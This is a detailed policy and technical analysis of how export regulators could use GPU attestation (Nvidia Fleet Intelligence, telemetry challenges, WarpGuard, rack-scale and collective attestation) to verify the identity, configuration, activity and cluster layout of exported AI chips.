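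Nvidia's *RPM Installation* says that Fleet Intelligence attestation supports only Blackwell and newer GPUs and "applies to non-CC mode systems", meaning systems whose GPUs are not in confidential-computing mode. TRT World had reported that the location feature would rely on the GPUs' confidential-computing functions. Both can be true if TRT World meant the signing keys and attestation software that Nvidia developed for confidential computing, which a GPU can use without encrypting its work.

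This choice benefits honest operators, who avoid the confidential mode's slower training and keep their performance counters. But the regulator gets no report from the processor showing which driver and agent the server is running. Fleet Intelligence therefore gives fairly strong evidence about the GPU's firmware but much weaker evidence about everything around it.

Hopper GPUs, including the H100, the H200, and the H20 and H800 that Nvidia adapted for China, can use Fleet Intelligence but cannot attest through it. For these chips, BIS would see only host telemetry. Even the identity of each GPU would come from software on the owner's server, so a dishonest owner could keep reporting chips that were no longer there.

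The gap matters because many Hopper chips are already abroad and remain valuable. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow exports of the H200, a Hopper chip, to China. A neocloud with both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs could show BIS perfect results for the Blackwell GPUs while having no signed evidence for the Hopper ones. Many of the 100,000 enrolled GPUs may also lack signed evidence, since Nvidia does not say how many can attest.

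Hopper GPUs seem to have the necessary hardware, since NRAS already accepts reports from the H100. An inspector could therefore attest them separately, though this would probably require confidential mode and more work from the operator. Nvidia could also extend Fleet Intelligence to cover them. TRT World reported that the company was exploring ways to bring the location feature to Hopper and the older Ampere generation.

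### Nvidia's five roles

When BIS relies on a result from Fleet Intelligence, it relies on Nvidia in five different ways.

| Nvidia's role | What BIS has to take on trust |
|---|---|
| Making the keys | Nvidia and its suppliers kept no copies of the chips' secrets |
| Vouching for the keys | Nvidia certifies only genuine GPUs |
| Setting the reference values | The listed firmware does what Nvidia claims, and every customer gets the same version |
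| Running the verifier | Nvidia applies the checks correctly and passes on every failure |
| Selling the chips | Nvidia will report a problem even if it costs the company a customer |

BIS can't check the first of these from outside. Nvidia's terms for a research version of its attestation service list a "device unique identity key pair" among the information it collects from a customer's GPU, and a pair would include the private key. Nvidia probably meant the public key, which is all a verifier needs, but only Nvidia could show that it holds no private keys.

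Chipmakers normally hold the first four roles. Intel, for example, makes its processors' keys, certifies them, publishes reference values and sells an attestation service. A bank that uses the service has little reason to suspect Intel of helping a cloud company steal the bank's data, because Intel would gain nothing. In an export audit, however, a chipmaker acting as verifier may lose money when a customer fails.

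### Reasons to let Nvidia do it

Nvidia knows its products better than any outside verifier could. It can recognise a harmless failure, such as one caused by running an old driver on a GPU with a repaired memory channel. BIS might mistake the same failure for tampering and stop a legitimate shipment. Nvidia is also the first to learn of a flaw in a firmware version, and can update the reference files the same day.

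The arrangement is also quick to introduce. Nvidia can write a requirement into its dealings with customers without waiting for Congress to pass a law or BIS to build a system. Major changes to a chip's design and manufacture typically take two to three years, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, but Fleet Intelligence works with GPUs that customers already own.

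Nvidia says the agent should use less than 1 per cent of a server's processor time. For location checks, CSIS estimates that a firmware update would cost under $1 million and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 trusted servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or about $25,000 per server. These costs are small compared with the $500 million or more that CSIS estimates for designing a leading AI chip.

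Nvidia also has commercial leverage over neoclouds, which have good reason to satisfy their supplier if they want next year's GPUs. A neutral laboratory could only write a critical report. Nvidia's leverage works best on companies that plan to keep buying.

### Reasons not to rely on Nvidia alone

The most obvious objection is Nvidia's conflict of interest. Suppose a customer with $1 billion of orders has 500 GPUs that stop reporting. Without forging any signatures, Nvidia could call this a network fault, give the customer six months to fix it and tell BIS nothing. Most of Nvidia's discretion is in how it interprets failed or missing attestations, and attestation doesn't constrain that.

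Nvidia also has reasons to be strict. It needs export licences, and a scandal could hurt it far more than losing one customer. It has created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both the chief executive and the board, and has also announced a new board committee for national security and export controls. These changes may well improve compliance, but everyone involved still answers to the company. BIS would be better placed if it received each failure report when Nvidia did and could see how Nvidia resolved the failure.

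Concentrating the roles also creates a single point of failure. If NRAS stops working, no Fleet Intelligence customer can get a new result. If someone stole the key Nvidia uses to sign its reference files, altered firmware could pass everywhere at once. Other verifiers only partly reduce this dependence on Nvidia. Intel's has a local mode that checks GPU evidence without sending it to NRAS, which reduces the effect of an outage, but it still gets reference files and certificate status from Nvidia. Trustee, an open-source verifier that companies can run themselves, sends GPU evidence to NRAS by default, according to Nvidia's instructions.

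#### The H20 episode

Foreign governments may instead object that an Nvidia verifier is an arm of the US government. In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20. According to CSIS, the Chinese officials cited claims by US experts that the chips could track users' location or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoor. The summons came weeks after the Trump administration reversed a restriction on selling the H20 to China.

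CSIS treats the episode as a warning about the US chip industry's reputation. It compares the risk to that of the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with keys that the government could access. European and Asian companies responded by advertising alternatives without such access. CSIS expects that tracking requirements could similarly help European and Israeli chipmakers that present themselves as neutral, and that China would cite the requirements as a reason to buy domestic chips.

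The comparison with Clipper is rather loose. Clipper was meant to let the government read private messages, whereas Fleet Intelligence reports on the condition of hardware, through an agent whose code anyone can read. Beijing also had reasons to promote its own chipmakers whatever Nvidia did. The H20 case still shows that public discussion of tracking can cause commercial problems even for a chip that has no tracking feature. Fleet Intelligence also sends a US company a minute-by-minute record of how busy a foreign data centre is, which a government could object to even if it didn't suspect a backdoor.

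Attestation cannot settle the dispute, because a valid report would show that an H20 runs Nvidia's firmware, which is what Chinese officials claim to distrust. Independent reviewers with access to the source code could better address their concern. CSIS recommends that the US standards agency, NIST, lead a feasibility review before the government requires security features on chips. A NIST review might satisfy American allies, but China would probably want its own reviewers.

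### Dividing up the roles

BIS could reduce its dependence on Nvidia in several ways. Each affects different roles, and none of them stops Nvidia from being the seller.

| Arrangement | What it takes away from Nvidia | What remains with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier run by the regulator | Running the verifier | Keys, certificates and reference values |
| Several verifiers that must agree | Sole control of the verdict | Keys, certificates and reference values |
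| Second endorser | Sole power to vouch for a chip | Reference values, the verifier and usually the keys |
| Audited key ceremony | No role, but outsiders can check how it makes keys | All five roles |
| Publicly logged results | No role, but it cannot secretly change a result | All five roles |

#### A verifier run by the regulator

If BIS ran the verifier, it would see every failure itself. The computing would be trivial. Checking 100,000 GPUs once a day means

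100,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.2 checks per second

which one ordinary server could probably handle. Staff would be a bigger expense. If just 0.1 per cent of the checks failed for innocent reasons, BIS would have 100 failures to investigate every day. CSIS describes the agency as under-resourced already, so it would probably still ask Nvidia to explain most of them. It could at least choose which explanations to test with an inspection.

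BIS would also need a formal agreement with Nvidia. The terms for the research version of Nvidia's attestation service prohibit production use and require customers to get written approval before using its output to develop competing products. A government verifier would need guaranteed access to reference files and revocation data, including during a dispute with the company.

Foreign governments might like this arrangement even less than the present one. A data centre operator in Malaysia may accept its supplier checking its GPUs but object to reporting daily to the US Commerce Department.

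#### Several verifiers that must agree

One answer is to send the same evidence to several verifiers, for example Nvidia, BIS and an authority in the country where the data centre is. The host country could then see what Nvidia and BIS see. The parties would have to decide how many verifiers must agree.

Suppose each verifier has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing a bad GPU, through error or corruption, and a 1 per cent chance of wrongly failing a good one or being offline. If their mistakes are independent, requiring all three to agree gives

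chance of a wrong pass = 0.05³ = 0.0125%

chance of a wrong failure = 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

The table compares this with the alternatives.

| Rule | Bad GPU passes | Good GPU fails |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 5% | 1% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.01% | 3% |

Requiring two of three verifiers to pass a GPU gives fewer wrong passes and fewer wrong failures than using a single verifier, and no single government or company can block a good GPU. Requiring all three gives the fewest wrong passes, but it triples the number of wrong failures compared with a single verifier and gives every party a veto.

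This calculation is weak because it assumes that the verifiers' mistakes are independent. All three would use Nvidia's certificates and reference values, so if Nvidia listed a bad firmware version as acceptable, all three would almost certainly pass it. Separate verifiers therefore protect against a dishonest or faulty verdict but not against a dishonest manufacturer. To protect against a dishonest manufacturer, at least one verifier would have to get its reference values from an independent review of the firmware.

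#### A second endorser

An inspector could act as a second endorser alongside Nvidia by testing each GPU before export, having it sign a nonce, and issuing a second certificate for its public key. Verifiers would accept only GPUs with both certificates. Nvidia could then no longer fill a gap in the register with a certificate for a GPU that did not exist. Inspecting every chip would be slow, but the exporter already has to handle and record each shipment.

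The second certificate would not help if someone had kept a copy of the GPU's private key, because the copy would match both certificates. Guarding against that requires a second key from a different maker, as in Apple's cloud, perhaps in a separate security chip on the same board. For export control, the security chip would also have to show that it was still attached to the same GPU, or the owner could keep the chip and sell the GPU.

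#### Audited key ceremonies

A key ceremony is a scripted procedure for creating or using an important key in front of witnesses. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, films its ceremonies and has volunteers from several countries take part. Nvidia could do the same for the root key of its certificate chain. BIS could then be more confident that nobody had secretly copied it.

The keys inside the GPUs are harder to audit, because factories install them in huge numbers. Auditors would have to examine the equipment that programs the fuses and return unannounced to see whether it had changed. It would be cleaner for each chip to generate its own secret and release only the public key, so that auditors could concentrate on the chip's design. Neither approach would prove anything about the GPUs that Nvidia has already sold.

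#### Publicly logged results

Nvidia could also publish a timestamped hash of every result in a transparency log. The public would not see which company had passed or failed, but BIS could later ask Nvidia for the original results and check them against the hashes. To stop anyone from guessing a short result such as "pass" and testing its hash, Nvidia would add a long random number to each result before hashing it.

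A log would prevent Nvidia from changing last month's fail to a pass after BIS announced an audit. It would not reveal a result that was false when Nvidia first recorded it. But it could expose omissions if every GPU in the export register needed a daily entry, because BIS would see that an entry was missing even if neither Nvidia nor its customer reported it.

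## Which settings and activity are worth attesting

A verifier, whoever runs it, can only check what the chips report. An export regulator would probably first want to know whether the chip is the one the licence covers, whether anyone has changed a limit on its performance, whether it is connected to more chips than the licence allows, and whether it is in heavy use. The table lists ten things a GPU could report to help answer these questions, and shows whether Nvidia's GPUs report them today.

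| Parameter | Regulator's question | In today's GPU report? | Who signs it | How fast it changes | What it reveals about the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is this the licensed chip? | Yes | GPU | Never | Which chips the customer holds |
| Firmware version | Does it run approved firmware? | Yes | GPU | At a reset | How promptly it installs updates |
| Debug state | Does anyone have engineers' access? | Yes, as a claim in the verifier's result | Verifier | Rarely | Very little |
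| Confidential-computing mode | Does the chip hide its work from the server? | Unclear | GPU, if included | At a reset | Whether it has sensitive work |
| Clock and power limits | Has anyone changed the chip's top speed? | Probably not, if the owner can set them | Nobody | In seconds | How it tunes its machines |
| Memory | How large a model could be running? | Disabled memory channels affect the measurements; memory in use does not | GPU for the channels, nobody for use | Constantly, for memory in use | Approximate size of its models |
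| Partitioning | Do several users share the chip? | Probably not | Nobody | In minutes | How it divides or rents out GPUs |
| Active links | Is the chip part of a larger cluster? | Probably not for a single GPU | Nobody | When someone rewires it or a link fails | Size and layout of its cluster |
| Utilisation | Is the chip busy now? | No | Nobody | Constantly | Its working pattern |
| Operation counters | How much computing has it done? | No | Nobody | Constantly | Scale of its training runs |

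Several of the negative entries arise because verifiers compare measurements with fixed reference values, so a measurement can't include anything that honest owners change from day to day. If a GPU's power limit were part of a measurement, every customer who lowered it to save electricity would fail attestation. Nvidia could put such values elsewhere in the signed report, but the verifier would then need a rule for judging them.

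The entry for confidential-computing mode is unclear because Nvidia does not label the individual measurements in its GPU reference files. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, a user understood the report to confirm that the mode is active. There is also more than one mode to confirm, since release notes from NVIDIA (2025) list single-GPU protection separately from "Protected PCIe", which covers eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches that connect them.

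Labels showing what each measurement covers would help most with performance limits. The owner sets some of these limits, usually to save power, and a regulator has little reason to care about those. The manufacturer sets others permanently. The H800, for example, has a slower NVLink connection than the H100 because of US export rules. A change to a limit stored in the fuses would probably make attestation fail, but a regulator can't confirm from the reference file that any measurement covers the limit. For some of its networking devices, NVIDIA does identify which measurements hold the device identifier, the firmware hashes and the minimum firmware security versions.

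### Why activity is harder to attest than configuration

Nvidia can publish one correct hash for each firmware release, but it can't publish a correct value for activity, because two honest customers with identical GPUs will do different amounts of work, and a reading is out of date a second later.

To attest activity, a chip has to keep a running total that the regulator can compare with a limit or with the owner's declaration. The performance counters on current GPUs are unsuitable because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, users can control and reset them. Signing their readings would not be enough either. If the owner's driver read a counter and passed the number back to the GPU to sign, the owner could change the number before it was signed. The chip therefore has to count, store the total and sign it without relying on the owner's software.

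The chip also has to keep the total when it is switched off. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is too slow to record every operation and wears out with frequent writes. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total at intervals, such as once an hour, and adding a capacitor with enough energy to save the latest value if the power fails. Without the capacitor, each power cut could erase up to an hour of counting.

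Designers also have to choose what to count. Arithmetic operations are the most relevant to most AI rules. Traffic between chips can indicate that many of them are training one model, while energy use shows how heavily a chip is being used. O'Gara and colleagues cite a proposal by James Petrie to count only clock cycles, which are easy to track and hard to tamper with. A cycle count gives an upper limit on the arithmetic, because a chip can do only a limited number of operations per cycle. It does not show whether the chip spent those cycles training a model or forecasting the weather.

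A single chip's count would mean little by itself. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second with the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. In a 30-day month, that makes

10¹⁵ × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. About 3,900 H100s running at full speed would take a month to reach that threshold. A regulator would have to add up the operation counts from all the chips that took part, and would need separate evidence of how the chips were connected.

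Ansari compares three ways to build such a meter. The first, also Petrie's, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block has an allowance that falls as the chip works, and needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would take up at most

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

which is 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. The second puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it watches all the data that enters or leaves the AI chip. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip. The third adapts the existing counters, which is the cheapest option and, in Ansari's view, the weakest against a dishonest owner. He would use adapted counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and the guarantee processor for international agreements.

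Even accurate counts need interpretation. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, using readings such as power, network traffic and memory use. Because large training runs are rare, most of the jobs such software flags could still be something else. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are large training runs, and the software is wrong about 5 per cent of jobs of either kind. It would correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs, so about one in six flags would be right. Nobody has systematically tested such software against owners who deliberately disguise their work.

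### Inferring use from timing and memory

A regulator could instead try to infer a GPU's activity without trusting any of its counters. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assuming that the owner may have altered both the server and the GPU. In their tests, a challenger sends the GPU one of four kinds of task and times the reply, because a GPU busy with other work should take longer.

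| Task | What the GPU has to do | What other work would slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try many inputs until one has a hash below a target | Work that needs computing power or fast memory |
| Verifiable delay function | Square a large number over and over, each time starting from the last result | Work on the general-purpose cores |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply large matrices that the challenger chooses | Work on the tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI |
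| Memory residency | Hash random data that should already be in the GPU's memory | Work that needs the space the data occupies |

Proof of work gives noisy results because the GPU is guessing. If each guess succeeds with probability *p*, the GPU needs 1/*p* guesses on average, but it may be lucky or unlucky. The solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The average of *N* solving times therefore has a relative error of about

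1/√*N*

With 300 solutions, as in several of the experiments, the error is about 6 per cent, so a light workload that slowed the GPU by a few per cent could easily go unnoticed. The delay function is more predictable because its number of steps is fixed.

In the matrix task, the challenger can check the answer without repeating the work. To test whether *C* is really the product of *A* and *B*, it picks a random vector *r* and checks, allowing for rounding, that

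*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

With a simple choice of *r*, each round has at most a one-in-two chance of missing a wrong answer. Monfared and colleagues use five rounds, which would reduce the chance to at most about 3 per cent. For their matrices, which had 32,768 rows and columns, five rounds take less than a two-thousandth of the arithmetic that the multiplication needs.

The memory test proceeds differently:

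1. The challenger fills part of the GPU's memory with random data, which the owner cannot compress.
2. After a random wait of up to two minutes, it sends a nonce.
3. The GPU hashes the data together with the nonce, reading from memory in an order that nobody could predict.
4. The challenger checks the result and how long it took.

An owner who needs the space could move the random data to the server's own memory, but the GPU would then have to fetch it over a slower connection. The extra delay is roughly the amount of data fetched divided by the connection's speed.

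#### What the tests detected

Monfared and colleagues ran these tasks on two Nvidia GPUs, the H100 and the older and much smaller T4, while language models ran on the same chip. On the T4, a small model that used about 2 GB of memory delayed the proof of work moderately, and one that used about 9 GB delayed it more. Competing models also affected the delay function, but the effect depended on whether a model relied on the general-purpose cores or the tensor cores. On the H100, larger models delayed the matrix task longer.

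The memory test gave the clearest result. On an H100 with 60 GB of random data, the reply took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's memory than when it was on the GPU. Monfared and colleagues call the two cases trivial to distinguish. The delay also appeared when they ran a 72-billion-parameter model, because the model and the random data did not both fit on the GPU. They could still detect the difference when the challenger connected over a network.

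They did not calculate how often the tests would give a false alarm or miss real activity, and they leave the choice of thresholds to future work. This is a serious gap for a regulator. A random wait of up to two minutes means about one test a minute per GPU, so 1,000 GPUs would undergo 1.44 million tests a day. If one test in 10,000 gave a false alarm, the regulator would have 144 to investigate every day. A congested network or a hot GPU that has lowered its clock speed could cause a false alarm.

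The memory test would also miss any model small enough to fit beside the random data. An H100 typically has 80 GB of memory, so the test leaves about 20 GB free, more than enough for the 9 GB model used on the T4. An honest customer loses three quarters of the memory they paid for. Monfared and colleagues found that the test hardly slowed the models they ran or increased power use, but a model that needs the whole GPU could not run alongside it. The test therefore makes more sense for a GPU that its owner has declared idle than for one in use. The other three tasks take up less memory, but they run continuously and use extra power. The proof of work and the delay function also noticeably slow the customer's work.

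The answer also isn't tied to a particular chip. Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences, which vary between GPU models but not between GPUs of the same model. They accept that an identical GPU could do the task instead. This is a serious limitation for export control, because data centres commonly have thousands of identical GPUs. Having the licensed GPU sign the answer would not prove that it had done the work. A regulator could challenge every registered GPU at the same moment, so that none was free to do another's task. But unregistered GPUs could still do it, and the challenge would interrupt all the customers at once.

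### WarpGuard: checking the path a program takes

A count or a delay indicates how hard a GPU is working, but not which program is running. A program's hash identifies it when it loads, but an attacker may later exploit a flaw to change how it behaves. *WarpGuard*, by Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Nvidia, attests the path that a program takes while it runs. Engineers could already do this for ordinary processors, and WarpGuard extends the method to programs that use a CPU and a GPU together.

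Before the program runs, the verifier needs a map of it made from a trusted copy. The map divides the program into short blocks of instructions and records which block may follow which. The check then works as follows:

1. WarpGuard inserts code into the CPU program that records each block it enters and each point where it starts work on the GPU.
2. When the CPU starts a GPU program, WarpGuard records a hash of that program, the number of threads and the point in the CPU program that started it.
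3. Inserted code in the GPU program records the blocks it enters.
4. The verifier checks that every recorded step appears on the map, and that the CPU program was allowed to start that GPU program, with those settings, at that point.

The last check covers cases that looking at either processor alone would miss. In an example from Lindenmeier and colleagues, a robot has several approved vision models, and an attacker replaces the obstacle detector with another approved model that rarely reports obstacles. Both programs would have valid hashes and follow valid paths, but the robot would be using the wrong model.

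A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so recording each one separately would produce far too much data. Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose active threads all execute the same instruction. WarpGuard therefore has one thread make the record for the whole group, which cuts the number of records by a factor of up to 32. If the group splits at a branch, each part makes its own record. Even so, one benchmark produced 2.52 billion GPU records of 16 bytes each, or about 40 GB.

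Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced a published attack that diverts a GPU program into a function it should never call. A hash taken at loading would not have revealed the attack, because the function was part of the approved program. WarpGuard's verifier detected it by finding a step that was not on the map. They did not run the attacks on the link between CPU and GPU, but they explain why the design should detect them.

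#### Overhead and limits

The WarpGuard tests ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices. The table shows how many times slower programs ran with WarpGuard. Recording only the start of each function on the GPU slows programs less than recording every block, but shows the program's path in less detail.

| Workload | Every block | Start of each function |
|---|---|---|
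| SPECaccel, a set of scientific programs | 2.4–128 times slower (mean 39.3) | 1.2–113 times slower (mean 26.7) |
| Eight AI models for images | 15.5–120 times slower | 1.9–6.9 times slower |

The worst figures for the scientific programs overstate the slowdown for long jobs, because WarpGuard inserts its code the first time each GPU program runs. One benchmark that normally finished in 0.56 seconds spent 63.7 seconds on this step. Another ran the same GPU program 1,000 times, and recording function starts slowed it by a factor of only 1.4. Even so, a slowdown by a factor of 1.9 would turn a 30-day training run into one of 57 days. Most of the overhead comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the code. Some CPUs can record a program's path in hardware with less than 5 per cent overhead, but Lindenmeier and colleagues know of no public equivalent for Nvidia GPUs.

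WarpGuard would be unsuitable for monitoring an exporter's customers even on faster hardware. It is designed for robot operators who want to detect outside attackers, so it relies on the operating system, the GPU driver and the recording software being trustworthy. In an export case, the customer under suspicion controls all three. The prototype is also incomplete, since it collects the CPU's path without checking it and a person has to compare the GPU launches with the rules. It also cannot map GPU programs that AI frameworks such as PyTorch sometimes generate while they run.

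Customers would also object, because making the map requires a copy of their programs. Even a correct path wouldn't show how long a model had trained or on what data. The method might be more useful for a small program that the regulator relies on, such as one that adds up readings from many GPUs. That program could be public and would rarely change, so mapping it would be easy and reveal nothing about the customer.

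### Choosing what to report

A parameter is worth attesting if its value would affect what the regulator does, the chip can sign it without relying on the owner's software, and honest owners should rarely produce a suspicious value. The regulator must weigh the usefulness of attesting the parameter against what it reveals about the customer.

Identity, firmware version and debug state easily meet this standard. Nvidia's attestation already covers them, they change rarely, and they reveal little. The manufacturer's own performance limits should be included too once Nvidia labels the relevant measurements. Active links are worth including if a licence restricts the size of a cluster, and an operation count is worth including if a rule depends on the amount of training. A monthly total would be enough for such a rule and would reveal much less than a reading every minute.

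The other parameters are poor candidates. Owners have ordinary reasons to change power limits, divide a GPU among users or leave it idle, so a regulator would learn little from this information. The same is true of memory use, which also reveals a model's approximate size. Confidential-computing mode matters only if the regulator relies on evidence from inside the protected area.

Privacy is a good argument for keeping the list short. O'Gara and colleagues note that communication patterns between chips reflect how a developer divides a model among them, which may be a trade secret. They also warn that leaks, or even the fear of leaks, could make competing developers race harder.

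False alarms are another reason to keep the list short. If each value is equally likely to fail wrongly, a list of twenty will cause about five times as many false alarms as a list of four. Even stable settings can cause them, as when genuine Hopper GPUs failed attestation because of repaired memory channels. Nvidia's software has separate error codes for an invalid signature, a wrong nonce and a mismatched driver or VBIOS version, which makes some failures easier to sort. A regulator could treat an invalid signature as urgent and a version mismatch as a probable maintenance problem.

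A longer list would make it harder for an owner to break the rules while keeping every value plausible. A GPU with a very low operation count should not also show high energy use and heavy traffic to other chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest counting several things partly for this reason, and partly because the best indicator may change as training methods do. If developers switched to a kind of arithmetic that the chip did not count, a regulator with only one counter would have no useful measurement.

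This argument works only if the owner can't falsify all the values in the same way. Twenty readings from one driver are hardly better than one, because whoever controls the driver can make them agree. If three separate parts of the chip each kept and signed their own counter, those counters would be much stronger evidence.

As a reasonable compromise, the chip could keep several counters but routinely report only one. If something looked wrong, the regulator could ask for the others, with the owner's knowledge. An owner would then have to keep all the counters consistent without knowing which the regulator would request, and an honest customer would seldom have to disclose more than a monthly total. Chips already in use have no such counters, so they can attest only their identity, firmware version and debug state.

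## Attesting a whole cluster

Developers train large models on thousands of GPUs, so a regulator that has checked one chip still knows little about the cluster it belongs to. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner could report some of the chips in a training run and conceal the rest. The regulator needs to know which chips work together, whether it has a report from each one, and whether the owner is using others it hasn't disclosed.

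Nvidia's data-centre GPUs often come in an eight-GPU server or a 72-GPU rack called the NVL72. In both, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink through dedicated switch chips, and separate network cards connect them to other machines.

### The eight-GPU server

The Hopper version of the server has four NVLink switches. In Protected PCIe mode, one confidential virtual machine controls all eight GPUs and all four switches, and attestation covers the configuration of both, according to Nvidia. A verifier would therefore check 13 signed reports: eight from the GPUs, four from the switches and one from the processor. Intel's combined service can handle the processor and GPU reports together.

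A customer using Hopper GPUs needs the switch reports because traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted, and a switch with altered firmware might read or change it. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic before it reaches the switches, so Asad and Grunseid describe attesting their eight-GPU Blackwell server with the processor's report and the GPU's. They also found that in confidential mode the switches can no longer copy one GPU's data to several others at once.

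An export regulator would still want reports from the switches, because they could help show which GPUs are connected. It would also want reports from the network cards, which are not among the 13. Nvidia's ConnectX-7 card can attest its own firmware, but the verifier has to request and check that report separately.

### The 72-GPU rack

A Blackwell NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, according to Nvidia's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist*. Nvidia's *Appendix B* lists the parts of each compute tray in the GB300 version: four GPUs, two Nvidia Grace processors, four ConnectX-8 network cards, one BlueField-3 card for storage and management traffic, and a TPM.

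Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* lists six sources of signed evidence in each GB200 switch tray. Five are security chips that measure the firmware of the two switches, the management controller, a programmable logic chip and the tray's processor. The sixth is a TPM, which measures the software that starts the tray's operating system.

| Part | Number in the rack | Signed reports |
|---|---|---|
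| GPUs | 72 | 72 |
| ConnectX-8 network cards | 72 | 72 |
| BlueField-3 cards, with two roots of trust each | 18 | 36 |
| TPMs in the compute trays | 18 | 18 |
| Switch trays, with six sources each | 9 | 54 |
| Total | | 252 |

To collect evidence from a switch tray, the verifier logs in to the tray's management controller, sends a nonce for each of the five security chips and fetches the signed results when they are ready. The TPM's evidence comes from the tray's own processor, through a different network connection. If someone using the tray's command line leaves out the nonce, the management controller generates one, so a regulator should insist on supplying its own. The regulator would also need the owner's login details or help.

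This procedure produces separate reports and leaves the verifier to work out whether they describe one machine. All 252 could be genuine even if the GPUs were in one building and the switches in another. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, raised this problem in a conference talk about extending attestation to whole racks. Among the industry's unsolved problems, they listed tying separate components into one trusted system so that nobody can relay or substitute a report.

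The Grace processor leaves another gap. Nvidia's comparison of its processors lists confidential computing as unavailable on Grace but supported on its successor, Vera. A tray's TPM can sign measurements of the software that started the machine, but Grace cannot produce a report on a confidential virtual machine, as an Intel or AMD processor can. The next table shows how far the protection on each kind of link extends.

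| System | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU | To other servers or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Hopper GPUs | Encrypted | Unencrypted, but the switches attest | Outside the GPU and switch evidence |
| Eight Blackwell GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted | Outside the GPU evidence |
| 72 Blackwell GPUs with Grace | No confidential mode on the processor | The switches attest; documented encryption covers up to eight GPUs | The network cards attest their firmware |
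| 72 Rubin GPUs with Vera | Encrypted | Encrypted | The network cards attest and can encrypt traffic |

The limit of eight comes from Nertney and Mandakolathur, who describe encrypted NVLink for up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. The entries for Vera Rubin come from Nvidia's own description and from VentureBeat, which reports that the system encrypts every connection among the rack's GPUs and processors. Even in Vera Rubin, a network card's attestation report identifies the card and its firmware but not the machine at the other end of the cable.

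### One summary for many devices

Computer scientists have studied how to attest large groups of devices since at least 2015, when Asokan, Brasser and colleagues published *SEDA*. They had in mind swarms of small connected devices, such as sensors and controllers in a factory, which may have little battery power and no direct connection to the verifier. Their answer, now called collective attestation, is to have the devices check one another:

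1. Before the devices go into use, their operator gives each one a certificate for its key and another with the correct hash of its software.
2. When two devices become neighbours, they check each other's certificates and agree on a shared key.
3. The verifier sends a nonce to any one device, which passes the request to its neighbours. They pass it on in turn, and each device treats the neighbour that first asked it as its parent. The result is a tree.
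4. Devices at the ends of the branches measure their software and send the results to their parents.
5. Each parent checks its children, adds up the results from their branches and passes two totals upwards: how many devices replied and how many passed.
6. The device at the top signs the final totals, and the verifier compares them with the number of devices it expected.

The work happens in parallel, so the time depends mainly on the depth of the tree. If every device has two children, 17 levels are enough for

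2¹⁷ − 1 = 131,071 devices

and the verifier still receives only one short message.

The design assumes that an attacker may take over a device's software but cannot physically tamper with its protected hardware. An export regulator can't rely on that assumption. The tree also makes a breach more serious, because a compromised device directly below the top could report false totals for its whole branch, which is half the swarm.

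Later designs reduced this risk. *SANA* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2016) uses aggregate signatures, which combine many devices' signatures into one short one. Whoever combines them can leave a device out but cannot pretend that it signed. Nvidia's switch trays sign with ECDSA, a common method that has no standard way to merge signatures like this, so Nvidia would have to add new keys to use this approach. Another 2016 design, *DARPA*, has devices exchange regular signals and record any neighbour that stops sending them. Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues reasoned that an attacker would have to take a device offline for a noticeable time to tamper with it. A similar record in a GPU rack would also show when someone removed a tray.

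| Method | What reaches the regulator | What a dishonest collector could do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reports | Every signed report | Withhold reports |
| *SEDA* | Two totals | Invent results for every device below it |
| Aggregate signatures | One signature and a list of who signed | Leave devices out |

Separate reports look like the better choice for exported GPUs. They are the most transparent, and a data centre lacks the power and bandwidth shortages that made *SEDA* attractive.

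### Collecting every report

The volume of data is no obstacle. As calculated in the discussion of a government verifier, 100,000 GPUs reporting once a day produce about 1.2 reports a second. Including the switches, network cards and TPMs brings the total to 3.5 reports per GPU (252 ÷ 72), or about four a second. If each report and its certificates took up 10 kilobytes, the cluster would produce 3.5 gigabytes a day, about the size of a film.

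Determining the state of the whole cluster at one moment is harder. Suppose a regulator checks 2,400 GPUs in 24 hourly batches of 100, always in the same order. An owner could install the approved firmware on each batch shortly before its turn and go back to an older release afterwards. All 2,400 GPUs would pass every day, although about 2,300 would be running the older release at any given time.

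The regulator could instead broadcast one nonce to every GPU and set a short deadline. The GPUs can all sign at once, so the only bottleneck is sending the reports. To remove it, the site could hash all its reports into a Merkle tree, send only the root within, say, 30 seconds, and upload the full reports over the next hour. The owner could not add or replace a report after the deadline, because the root would no longer match.

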